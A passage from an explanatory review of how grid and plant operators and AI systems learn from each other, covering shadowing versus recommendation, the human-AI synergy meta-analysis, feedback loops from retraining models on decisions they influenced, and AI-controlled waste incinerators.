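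Shadowing could help both the person and the model by removing lapses. Suppose someone rates 80 of 100 aircraft correctly, gets 10 wrong through inattention and another 10 wrong by following a mistaken rule. A model that has learned this person's usual pattern repeats the rule-based errors but avoids the lapses, so it is right 90 times. The software shows a message in the 10 cases of inattention. If the person corrects all of them, their score rises to 90, and the model learns from cleaner examples.

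After that, the improvement stops, because no message appears for the 10 errors that come from the shared rule. To get past 90, they need outside information, such as feedback on the right answers, a simulator or a model of somebody else. The participants may therefore have learned mainly to apply their own strategies more consistently. Consistency is useful in a control room, especially on a night shift, but it would not correct a dispatcher's wrong idea of what a switching operation does.

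It is less obvious why recommendation did not help even while the software was running. A model of someone's usual pattern should also prevent lapses when it answers first. Participants may have ignored the proposals. They may also have accepted poor ones early on, before the model had enough examples, feeding its errors back into its training data. In shadowing mode, the model always receives at least one judgement that the person made independently.

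Telling people that the model disagrees also prompts them to look again, and a second look might help whatever the reason for it. The control group doesn't rule this out. Researchers could test it by adding a group that receives the same number of prompts at random moments. If that group improved as much, a simple reminder to double-check would be enough, without a model. The experiment also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends from labeling threats to harder decisions, such as a dispatcher devising a plan for an overloaded line.

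The developers have taken the result as a reason to prefer shadowing. In their flight-simulator study, Ramon Alaman and colleagues present the Cognitive Shadow as a system that warns pilots when they deviate from the expected decision, and cite the 2020 comparison in support. They have since added explanations that show how much each factor, such as speed or wind, contributed to the model's answer. They also suggest giving trainees feedback from a model of experts. This version could in principle teach trainees something new, because a model of experts could expose mistaken rules that a model of the trainee would share.

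### Later work with the Cognitive Shadow

The 2025 weather-avoidance experiment also used shadowing, but it can't confirm the earlier result because it had no correct answers to measure improvement against and no final round without the software.

Figures from Ramon Alaman and colleagues suggest that people don't accept every message. They imply that participants switched to the model's answer in only about a third of disagreements if the model had also learned from altered cases, compared with about half if it had not. In the group with altered cases, people who had made larger changes rejected more of the messages (a rank correlation of 0.50), and larger changes tended to make the models worse. Rejecting some messages is sensible if the model's purpose is to catch slips, but a person may also reject unfamiliar advice that would have taught them something.

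A newer project plans to study co-learning directly. For *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, 35 people, most of them students, classified ships in three 12-minute scenarios without any AI. They had to rate a ship as friendly if no more than two of its seven features looked suspicious, uncertain if three or four did, and suspect if five or more did. Some features changed during the scenario, so people had to keep checking them.

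Participants were right about 81% of the time, and their accuracy did not rise from one scenario to the next, so practice over such a short period probably does little. If people improve in the planned phases with the Cognitive Shadow, the software will be a more plausible cause, though a control group tested at the same time would be a better comparison than these earlier results.

Participants rarely overrated a ship, but they missed between 25% and 40% of the suspect ones, depending on the scenario, usually by calling them uncertain. A model that learns from such decisions could easily become too lenient as well, and would then give no warning when its user let a suspect ship pass. The researchers plan to add a second model that predicts when the first is unreliable. This could help if the second model learns from the correct classifications, but if it learns only from cases where the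 first model disagrees with the user, it will not detect the errors they share.

### Experts and software that sort messages

Other researchers try to design the exchange so that both sides have to learn. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023) presents a theory of such exchanges and a system called Fusion, built by Dov Te'eni and colleagues. In Fusion, experts and a machine learning model repeatedly classify text messages from online forums, give each other feedback, and adjust how they distinguish one kind of message from another.

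In one possible cycle, an analyst marks a message that offers "fresh logs" as criminal, because "logs" is slang for stolen passwords. The model has marked it as harmless because it associates the word with computer maintenance. The analyst sees the words that influenced the model and corrects it. In the next batch, the model flags a new phrase that keeps appearing in messages the analyst has marked as criminal, and the analyst realises that sellers have changed their vocabulary.

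The team developed Fusion in two case studies, one on drug trafficking and one on hacker attacks. *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* describes this earlier design work, which the team did because experts can't keep up with the volume of messages and software often misses the context. The team then ran two experiments to measure how much both people and models learned over eight cycles.

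Measuring both sides repeatedly is a better design than most because it lets researchers see whether one side's progress follows the other's. Rising scores would be evidence that the exchange helped only if people who sorted the same messages without it improved less. In this kind of work, the experts' own labels are usually the standard for judging the model, so researchers need a separate standard for judging the experts, such as a panel's verdict or evidence of what the sender later did.

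In *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues apply the same approach to signs of impending cyberattacks. They report that it makes threat detection more accurate and improves understanding of professional hackers. The gain in detection is for the experts and the software working together, so it doesn't show how well the experts would do alone.

Control rooms could borrow the regular exchange. A dispatcher and an engineer might review a week's disagreements between the dispatcher and the model and simulate each proposed remedy. They would have to do this after the event or in a simulator, because a wrong switching operation can cause another problem.

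### Rescuing earthquake victims with a robot

In the experiment by van Zoelen and colleagues, a virtual robot learned while people worked with it. A participant and the robot had to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift or break large rocks but could not predict which others would fall. The participant understood how rocks fall but could lift only small ones, so neither could do the job alone.

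The robot had three preset routines: picking up all rocks, playing a more passive role with large rocks, and breaking rocks. It had to learn which to use in each of the task's four phases. For each pairing of routine and phase, it stored a value that started at zero and was updated with a score based on how long the phase took and how much further harm the victim suffered. The scores were always negative, so untried routines had higher values than those the robot had tried. The robot therefore used each routine for one whole round before it began to choose by results.

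The 24 participants played an easy scene five times and a harder one three times, and rated how smoothly the collaboration went. The ratings started high, fell in the second and third rounds, and recovered. They fell again when the scene changed, then recovered once more. Van Zoelen and colleagues attributed much of this pattern to their design, because the routines in the second and third rounds were hard to understand. The recovery may reflect learning on both sides, the end of an awkward trial period, or both.

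The researchers thought the results suggested that the robot learned better when participants adapted more. But the only planned difference between the groups was that half of the participants thought aloud. To show that the robot's learning had helped people, the team would have needed another group working with a robot that did not learn. Having participants swap robots at the end would have shown whether they had learned to work with robots like this one or only with their own.

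The main result was a catalogue of 23 ways people and robots interacted. Five were stable, such as taking turns to work and wait. The other 18 were sudden changes, for example when a participant realised what the robot could do. Van Zoelen's *Human-Machine Co-Learning* concludes that people and machines jump from one stable strategy to another rather than adapting gradually. If dispatchers do the same, a monthly average of how often they accept advice could hide the most important moment, such as the night after which one of them stopped checking proposals.

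A related group of studies tried to teach people about the robot deliberately. *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022) uses "patterns" to mean planned interactions from which one partner should learn. TNO (2021), the Dutch research organisation behind the work, describes two of them. In one, the person reviewed a report of the robot's actions, and in the other, the person taught the robot something new. The 35 participants understood their partner better afterwards, but the collaboration did not become smoother and the team did not perform better.

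A researcher was secretly controlling this robot, so the robot itself did not learn. This method is reasonable for studying how people respond to a machine that doesn't exist yet, but it can't show that a machine learns from people. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, which covers 77 studies, nevertheless lists this study as "two-way" and describes its AI method as an ontology-based model. The label "co-learning" therefore doesn't reliably indicate what an experiment tested.

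van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, returned to the question with a new rescue task and compared planned learning activities with no such activities. Participants who had the activities knew more and understood the robot better. Team performance again did not improve. The researchers studied only the human side and describe the work as a first step towards studying both.

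Two studies had the same disappointing result. In the earlier one, participants tended to treat the robot as a tool and did not realise that learning about it would help the team, which may explain the result. The sessions may also have been too short for people to use what they had learned. Either way, a control room should not assume that a course on the model's strengths and weaknesses will improve decisions. Dispatchers could pass a test on when the model is unreliable and still accept its proposals at those times.

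### Why a person with AI often does worse than the better of the two

Expectations for all these systems should take account of a large meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which examined whether a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone, an outcome called synergy. If a person is right 80% of the time, the AI 90%, and the two together 87%, the person has benefited from the help, but synergy is negative because the AI does better alone.

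*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average result across 74 studies was negative. Combinations of a person and an AI tended to succeed when the person was better than the AI and to fail when the AI was better. Explaining the AI's answers or displaying its confidence made no clear difference.

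Berger and colleagues suspected that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In a typical study, participants had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no information about the right answers. Only ten of the 74 studies had conditions with outcome feedback, meaning that people learned the correct answer after each case. The team compared the results with and without it. Synergy here is in standard deviations, and the intervals are 95% credible intervals:

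| Conditions | Results | Synergy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The clearest result is that people who received explanations but never found out who was right did worse than the better partner alone. Feedback seems to help, especially together with explanations, but the evidence is tentative because both intervals for feedback include zero and no study assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to. The ten studies may also differ from the rest in other ways, although the pattern held when Berger and colleagues allowed for other study features one at a time.

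Even a clear benefit from feedback would not prove that people had become better at the task, because they might only have learned when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues found some sign of this in three studies with records of each decision. Participants came to follow a better AI more closely over time if they had useful information. Such learning is valuable in a control room, but only while the AI is available.

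A model that copies its user can also rule out synergy. In the aircraft ratings example, the model was right in 90 cases, including all 80 that the person got right. However well the two cooperate, they can't get more than 90 right, which is no better than the model alone. Synergy requires the dispatcher to know something that the model doesn't, such as what a colleague has just said on the telephone, and to recognise when it matters.

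Operators get some feedback from the plant. A dispatcher who switches a line can see whether the overload goes away, but not whether it would have gone away by itself or whether another remedy would have been cheaper. A simulator can test both possibilities soon after the event, so it may be as important for learning as the model that proposes the remedy.

### Choosing the kind of help a person gets

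If recommendations solve the problem at hand but teach little, software could vary the help it gives. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A program learns from records of earlier sessions which form of help tends to lead to the desired result for a given person at a given moment. "Offline" means that it learns without trying things out on new users. The designer chooses the desired result, which can be the person's learning as well as a correct decision.

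For a trainee dispatcher, the software might give a full recommendation, give a hint about which substation to look at, send a message only after a mistake, or offer no help. Suppose a recommendation leads to a correct remedy 90% of the time but the trainee learns nothing from it, while a hint leads to a correct remedy 86% of the time and raises the trainee's unaided success rate by half a percentage point. The hint lowers the chance of a correct remedy now by four percentage points, so it is the better choice if the trainee will face more than eight similar overloads without the software and the gain lasts that long. On a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, the hint is better even if the trainee will face only a few such overloads.

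In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) also let a program choose the form of support for each person, starting with no information about them. Their aim is better decisions, so someone who always does best with recommendations should keep receiving them. A program designed to promote learning would sometimes withhold recommendations from the same person. The people running a control room would have to decide which aim comes first, and their choice should probably differ between a quiet morning and an emergency.

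The practical obstacle is that the program can measure what operators have learned only from decisions they made without help. Shadowing routinely provides such decisions, but a control room that used only recommendation mode would give the program no data for learning what teaches its operators.

### AI4REALNET's designs for grids, railways and air traffic

The European project AI4REALNET has turned the aim of helping operators learn into a design method. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, argue that software which only supplies answers is like a teacher who tells students the solution to a mathematics problem. They describe four other ways to support an operator:

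| Support mode | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Provides information or explanations | Marks a bottleneck that is starting to form |
| Exploration | Lets the operator try things out | Simulates two decisions side by side |
| Animation | Prompts the operator to think | Asks why the operator expects a certain outcome |
| Mirroring | Shows operators their own behaviour | Points out that a dispatcher always favours one class of service |

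The designer first chooses what the operator should get better at, which can be one of the three parts of situation awareness (noticing, understanding and anticipating) or making the decision. The designer then plans support for each step of a learning cycle that the education researcher David Kolb described: having an experience, reflecting on it, drawing a general lesson, and trying the lesson out.

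The busbar coupling at Landesbergen, which the dispatchers wrongly expected to relieve the line, makes a good exercise in anticipating. A replay on a training simulator could follow the four steps:

1. **Experience.** The trainee sees the grid as it was at 22:08, along with several ways in which the flows might develop. Before coupling the busbars, the trainee has to enter the expected change in current, for example −80 amperes.
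2. **Reflection.** The software sets the forecast beside the simulated result of +67 amperes and shows where the current went. It then asks, in the words of Hamouche and colleagues' example, "Which network indicators led you to expect this outcome?"
3. **Generalisation.** The software displays the trainee's forecasts from earlier exercises, which may turn out to be too optimistic whenever power flows strongly from east to west. The trainee writes a rule with an exception: couple the busbars if the line is overloaded, unless the flow pattern looks like this one.
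4. **Trial.** The trainee changes the flows, reopens the route that construction work had closed, and predicts the effect of the coupling each time before the simulator shows it.

Transparency and exploration provide the first step, mirroring and animation provide the second and third, and exploration also provides the last. The exercise would not have helped the dispatchers at 22:08, when they had about two minutes. It belongs in training or in a quiet hour after the event.

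Most of these steps could be done with a grid simulator and a record of the trainee's forecasts, without an AI that learns from operators. A learned model becomes useful for mirroring because it can find unnoticed patterns in a person's decisions. It can also help select exercises that match those patterns. The Cognitive Shadow already does a simple kind of mirroring when it alerts people that a choice differs from their usual one.

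The forecasts could also help the model learn from operators. If the log had contained the dispatchers' forecast for the coupling, an algorithm that infers goals could have identified that they wanted to reduce the current but were wrong about how to do it. Recording forecasts would require operators to enter one more number.

Other parts of the project deal with how software can take guidance from people. CORDIS mentions inverse reinforcement learning, adjustable levels of autonomy, and a method for redrawing air traffic sectors that lets a person steer the search for a better layout.

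The published work contains designs and software tests, but no results from trials with operators. Hamouche and colleagues call their paper conceptual and describe the evaluation studies as still to come. By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. In *AINETUS*, Bessa gave April 2026 as the planned date for joining the software components on a machine at RTE. The project is due to run until March 2027. The test plans cover workload, trust and user experience, and CORDIS also lists co-learning and long-term effects as things to measure. To show that operators have learned, the trials will need a session in which they work without the software, and a comparison group that has had the same practice without it.

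## Theory and experiments on retraining a model on decisions it influenced

Once operators see a model's advice, their decisions partly reflect it, so a model retrained on those decisions learns partly from its own advice. In theory, repeated retraining often converges, but it can converge on a poor result. In experiments, people who worked with a biased model became more biased, and those who worked with an accurate one became more accurate.

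### How advice changes the log

Suppose that unaided operators respond to a certain overload with action A in 60% of cases and with action B in the rest. An engineer fits a model to their log and sets it to propose the most probable action, so it always proposes A. Half the time, operators follow the proposal without further thought. Otherwise they decide as they would have done anyway. The share of A in the new log is then

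0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

A model retrained on this log gives A a probability of 80%, although nobody has learned anything new about whether A works.

The test results improve as well. The original model matched 60% of decisions in the old log and matches 80% in the new one, although it has not changed. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in software that recommends items. Users react only to the items they see, so training on their reactions distorts the next model, and testing on them distorts the evaluation.

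The engineer can't work backwards from the 80% alone, because operators who ignore every proposal and prefer A 80% of the time would produce the same log.

If nothing else changes, the figure stays at 80% however often the engineer retrains the model, because it was already proposing A every time. A poor first model can do more damage. Suppose the engineer fitted it to a few unusual weeks, and it always proposes B. Operators then choose A in only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases, so the retrained model proposes B again. Retraining never corrects the mistake, even though operators prefer A when they decide for themselves. With a 60% preference for A, this happens whenever operators follow more than a sixth of the proposals without thinking.

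### Drifting habits and lost alternatives

Operators may also come to see the usual choice as the right one. Suppose the model always proposes A, and each year operators' own preference moves a tenth of the way towards the share of A in the log:

| | At first | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' own preference for A | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Share of A in the log | 80% | 88% | 93% |

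The log no longer settles at 80%, and B slowly disappears from it. If maintenance then rules out A, the model will have few recent examples of B, and operators will have had little practice with B.

The log also omits what B would have achieved in the cases where operators chose A. Banks have the same problem, because they find out whether people repay only if they lend to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on such data can end as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. In their example, translated into loans, all applicants would repay, but the model accepts only a group making up 10% of them. Retraining on that group's repayments makes the model as confident as it can be in its rule, and it keeps rejecting the other 90%. If the bank knew whether each applicant would have repaid, retraining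 would lead it to accept them all.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models that alter what they predict. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts such self-fulfilling predictions with self-negating ones, as when a hospital predicts that a patient will soon return and gives extra care that prevents the return. In a control room, a proposed switching operation tends to be self-fulfilling and an overload warning self-negating.

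In this theory, a model is stable if retraining it on the data it brings about produces the same model. The best model has the smallest prediction errors on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ, and their formula also fits the choice between A and B. Suppose the model displays a probability for A instead of a single proposal. Operators choose A in 60% of cases when the display shows 50%, and their rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point displayed above that. A display of 60% therefore leads them to choose A in 62.5% of cases. The retrained model displays 62.5%, which raises the rate to 63.1%, and the figures soon settle at 63.3%, where the model is stable.

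The best model displays 70%. Operators then choose A in 65% of cases, so the display is five percentage points too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.230 against 0.232) because operators have become easier to predict. This error doesn't measure how well the grid is run. A model that got operators to always choose A would make no prediction errors, even if A never relieved an overload. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

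A stable model can also be unhelpful. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, the prediction might settle at 30%. Doctors then give a mild treatment, the actual risk is 30%, and they can't tell from the data that they should have done more.

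### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the model's fit, and γ how sharply the penalty for error rises on either side of the best fit. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most the figure on the left. In the example with the displayed probability, each retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance. The same result limits the distance between the stable model and the best one when the model's influence on the data is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that this distance can be large when the influence is strong.

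Retraining may never settle if the data change abruptly in response to changes in the model. Suppose a model forecasts an overload every evening, and dispatchers prevent it by acting early. The log then contains no overloads, so the retrained model forecasts none and dispatchers stop acting. The overloads return, and the next model forecasts them again. A model that proposes only the most probable action creates a similar jump, because a change in its estimate from 49% to 51% reverses every proposal.

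In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic about strong influence. Hardt assumes that the outcome depends partly on the model's prediction and partly on a "stable signal" that the model can't affect. Suppose again that operators follow the model half the time and otherwise choose A in 60% of cases, but that the model now proposes A with the probability it estimates for A. If that estimate starts at 90%, A makes up 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of the next log and 67.5% of the one after, and its share approaches the operators' own 60%. If operators follow the model 90% of the time, the estimate still approaches 60%, but each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

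An engineer could calculate the operators' preference from the estimates of three successive versions of the model. If the estimates are 90%, 75% and 67.5%, they fall by 15 points and then by 7.5. The second drop is half the first, so operators must be following half of the proposals. Their own preference is then (75 − 0.5 × 90) / 0.5 = 60%. This works only if the preference and the rate of following stay constant. It also requires the estimates to change, so it fails for a log stuck at 80%.

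Hardt proves that retraining can recover the signal's direction even when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal, if engineers limit the size of the model's predictions. The model then ranks the options correctly, though its probabilities may be wrong. But in a control room, the stable signal is the operators' own preference, including any mistakes in it. If that preference drifts towards the model, retraining has no fixed signal to recover. Proposing actions at random in the right proportions would also be strange advice, so displaying the probabilities is probably more practical.

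### Whether people improve on the proposals

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) consider the quality of decisions instead of the accuracy of predictions. If each new model perfectly copies the decisions people made with the previous one, its proposals are as good as those decisions. Each version is therefore better than the last if people improve on the proposals, and worse if they make them worse. Quality levels off when people no longer change it. An engineer who measures only how often people and the model agree can't tell whether quality has been rising or falling.

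To see which is more likely, Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 people a packing puzzle. Participants chose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to get the most value within a weight limit. Some received proposals from one of six models of differing quality. People without proposals reached 90.9% of the best possible value. Those given proposals worth 72% of the best possible value reached 89.4%, and those given proposals worth 92% reached 92.6%.

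The researchers conclude that retraining would settle at about 92%, slightly above what people achieved alone, but they did not retrain any models. They had trained all six models on perfect solutions, and people might respond differently to a model that makes human mistakes. Participants sometimes submitted a solution worse than the model's proposal, although the screen showed the value of both. Software that kept the better of the two would have raised the level where retraining settles. A grid simulator could make that comparison for dispatchers.

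### A bias that passed from people to a model and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as sad.

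Another 50 people then worked with the network. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change their own. Their first answers were "sad" 50% of the time before they started working with the network, 51% in the first block of trials with it and 61% in the last. The bias did not grow when people learned from other people's answers instead. Participants changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the network but 11% of disagreements with a person.

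Part of the effect came from the label. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, participants reached only 55% in the last block. They reached about the same level when the answers came from people but were labeled "AI".

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. It had a bias of only three points after training on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", but it answered "sad" every time after training on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". If the inputs don't help to predict the answer, the most common answer is always the best guess. This is also how a model can turn a 60% preference for A into a proposal of A in every case.

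In a second experiment, which included the accurate system, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the accurate algorithm reduced errors by 3.6 points, and the biased one led to an average overestimate of 5 points. People also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

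In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, much as operators do in shadowing mode, and their first answers still changed over time. A log of first choices is therefore less influenced by the algorithm than a log of final choices, but it does not remain a record of unaided judgement.

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted, and they did not retrain the network on the more biased answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines repeated retraining, but of an image classifier, with no people involved between rounds. Over 90 rounds of training on data that included the classifier's own labels, a bias involving pictures of dogs grew. Overall accuracy still rose, by 2.4% when half of the samples carried the model's labels, because the dataset had become ten times as large, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

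### Operators who see the results

Participants in the faces experiment had half a second to look and were not told which answers were right. A dispatcher can run a load-flow calculation before acting and see afterwards whether the line is still overloaded. If the model keeps proposing an action that visibly fails, operators have good reason to stop following it, so a bias toward such actions should not grow for long.

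But the plant doesn't show whether another remedy would have been cheaper, so drift is most likely where a poor choice has no immediate consequence, such as in cost, equipment wear and safety margins.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found that experts who labelled clinical texts corrected the model's errors but took less initiative. Expert dispatchers who behaved the same way would reject bad proposals but look less often for remedies the model never proposes. The next log used for retraining would then contain fewer of the model's errors but also fewer new remedies.

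### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to record, with every decision, whether advice was on the screen, what it was and whether the operator had already chosen. This takes little storage, though the record won't show whether anyone read the advice. It should cover every program that advises operators. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* points out that a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents deaths, which distorts the data for a later model that predicts death. In a control room, a program that relieves overloads could similarly distort the data for one that forecasts them.

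The control room has to set aside some decisions for operators to make without the AI, because records alone do not provide unaided decisions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose this for medical risk scores. Doctors treat a random group of patients without seeing a score, and engineers fit the next version to that group. Those patients lose the benefit of the score, but the researchers argue that the alternatives are worse because they make the score less accurate for everybody. They prove that the total loss need grow only with the two-thirds power of the number of patients, so with a thousand times as many patients it is about a hundred times as large, or a tenth as much per patient.

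A control room would collect few unaided decisions. If it has 200 comparable overloads a year and operators handle 10% of them without advice, it gets 20 such decisions. The margin of error is then about 21 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a 60% preference from an 80% one. Withholding advice only in quiet periods would reduce the risk but wouldn't show how operators decide in busy ones. Replaying overloads on a training simulator would provide more decisions without endangering the grid, although operators may decide differently when nothing is at stake. Operators who use the model on other days may also still be influenced by it when they decide without it.

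Engineers can also give unaided decisions more weight. Suppose a log contains 100 unaided decisions, 60 of them for A, and 900 aided ones, 720 of them for A. The pooled share of A is 78%. Counting each unaided decision nine times lowers it to 70%, and it falls to 60% only if engineers leave out the aided decisions. Heavy weights make the estimate less reliable, because it then depends mostly on a few decisions. With a weight of nine, the 1,000 decisions give an estimate about as precise as 360 equally weighted ones would.

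Keeping old data can help or hinder retraining, depending on where the data came from. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that reusing data from earlier versions can help retraining converge. But Hardt's analysis of language models shows that accumulating model-influenced data slows recovery from an early error. Suppose a tenth of each round's data is independent of the model and the rest repeats its output. After 20 rounds, 12% of the original error remains if engineers train only on the newest data, but about three-quarters remains if they keep all the data and every batch, including the first, is the same size. A control room should therefore keep its log from before the model arrived, as long as the grid still resembles the one in the log, and be more willing to discard old decisions that operators made with the model's advice.

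The most thorough remedy is to score decisions by their results instead of by agreement. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts check decisions, or at least training only on those that are probably correct. The experts should not know what the model proposed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* reports that researchers updating a model that predicts delirium in intensive care hid its predictions from the people assessing the patients.

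Results can also be misleading when dispatchers act on a model's warnings. If the model warns of 100 overloads and dispatchers prevent 80 of them, those 80 warnings would look like false alarms in a simple comparison with the log. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports this effect in simulations with a hospital model, whose measured performance fell as treatment became more effective, although its predictions were as good as before. For a power grid, engineers can simulate what would have happened without the dispatchers' action, as Donnot and colleagues did with the French archive.

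A simulator can also estimate what the rejected alternative would have done. If it gives only a range, engineers can use Valdrighi and colleagues' method, which trains the model against a pessimistic estimate for the unobserved cases. In a simulated lending task, this came close to retraining with complete information. The method still depends on a good simulator because its guarantee improves as the range narrows.

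## Observation of working control rooms

AI now makes most of the combustion adjustments at some waste incinerators, and it has controlled a distillation column in Japan for more than four years. Some of this software learned from operators' actions, but much of it did not. The companies report how steadily the plants ran and how rarely people stepped in, but these results don't show how well operators would cope if the software failed.

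### Why incinerators need manual control

A waste-to-energy plant burns rubbish and uses the heat to make steam, usually for a turbine. Its fuel changes with every load the crane drops in. Wet kitchen waste burns slowly and gives off little heat, while dry plastic burns fast. Automatic controllers adjust the supply of waste and air, but Kojima (2021) reports in *Automatic plant operation utilizing AI and big data analysis in waste-to-energy plants* that skilled operators still had to intervene manually to keep the fire stable.

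Companies also have a commercial reason to automate this work. Kojima and Suzuki (2021), in *Automated Incinerator Operation Technology for Waste to Energy Plants*, explain that a company that builds a new plant in Japan now usually signs a contract to run it for about 20 years. The company then pays the operators, so it saves money if the plant needs fewer of them. Experienced operators are also becoming scarce.

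### How much the software learned from operators

JFE Engineering, where Kojima works, combined a program that analyses images of the fire with machine learning that finds patterns in operators' manual actions. Kojima dates the first automatic operation to July 2019. JFE began selling the system as BRA-ING a year later, and by November 2021 six plants were using it. According to Kojima and Suzuki, these plants can keep combustion stable without an operator watching or adjusting the fire.

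JFE's system is the clearest case of an incinerator company learning from an action log, but an analysis of manual actions can lead to different kinds of software. JFE could have trained a program to predict the operator's next adjustment from the image of the fire (behavioural cloning). It could also have turned patterns in the operators' actions into rules, as F. L. Smidth did for cement kilns in the 1970s. Engineers can read a rule and correct it when the waste changes, but they would have to retrain a clone on new examples. Yokogawa's *waste to energy* describes a combustion program called FuzEvent that draws on both past operating data and an analysis of experienced staff's procedures.

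Hitachi Zosen, now called Kanadevia, built a model that uses images of the fire from the last several tens of minutes to predict what it will look like next. Engineers added sensor readings and further control methods, then tested the system at the municipal incinerator in Mito in 2021 and 2022. Combustion deteriorated much less often, the number of manual actions fell by 86.4%, and the furnace ran stably for about 73 days under the combined control. The image model learned how fires develop rather than how operators respond to them, though its training data still reflected operators' actions if they were adjusting the recorded fires.

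Terasawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2022) explain in *AI Remote Monitoring and Operational Support System MaiDAS®* that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' MaiDAS system predicts the heating value of the waste, the amount entering the furnace and the state of combustion. They wanted to remove the effect of differences between operators. In *Approach to Highly Automated Operation*, a report on joint research with the city of Yokohama, Kato, Terasawa and colleagues (2023) also write about eliminating "human-dependent factors".

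Uniform control is the opposite of the personalised advice that researchers tested on air traffic controllers. It makes more sense at an incinerator, because the software acts by itself and nobody has to be persuaded to accept each adjustment. Steam flow and exhaust gases also provide a common standard for judging the result.

The companies' published summaries suggest this division:

| | Learned from operators' actions | Learned from other data or engineered |
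|---|---|---|
| JFE | Patterns in manual actions | Analysis of images of the fire |
| Hitachi Zosen | None mentioned | Forecasts of images, sensor readings, added control methods |
| Mitsubishi | None mentioned | Predictions of heating value, waste supply and combustion |

The large reductions in manual work at Mito and in Mitsubishi's plants show that software can replace many manual actions. A good forecast of the fire may be enough to achieve this, so the reductions are not evidence that copying operators works.

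### One operator per shift

Mitsubishi has published the most specific figures on staffing. *Labor Savings Achieved through Application of MaiDAS®* (Hino, Chiba and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseas plant with four incinerators, all of which began using MaiDAS in October 2024. The system has since controlled them for 94% of operating hours, and manual actions have fallen by about 76%. It controlled steam flow and exhaust gases at least as well as operators had by hand. In January 2025, the plant reduced staffing to one operator per shift.

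The two percentages imply that operators still step in while the system is running. Suppose they used to make 100 manual adjustments a day and now make 24. If they work at the old rate during the 6% of hours when the system is off, those hours account for 6 of the 24 adjustments. The other 18 correct or supplement the system while it is on. The estimate of 18 is too high if the system is usually off during start-ups and faults, when operators have more to do.

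How much practice each person loses also depends on staffing. If two operators used to split the 100 adjustments evenly and only one remains, that operator goes from making 50 to making 24, and so loses about half of the practice rather than three-quarters. But fewer people now get any practice, and a lone operator has no colleague in the room to notice a mistake.

A software failure could be harder to handle than these averages suggest. If the software stopped on all four incinerators at once, one person would have to do work that used to occupy a larger crew. Staff at a remote centre could help if they had access to some of the controls. A drill in which the system shuts down without warning, while a second crew stands by, would show the plant how hard such a failure is to handle.

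### Imitating chemical plant operators

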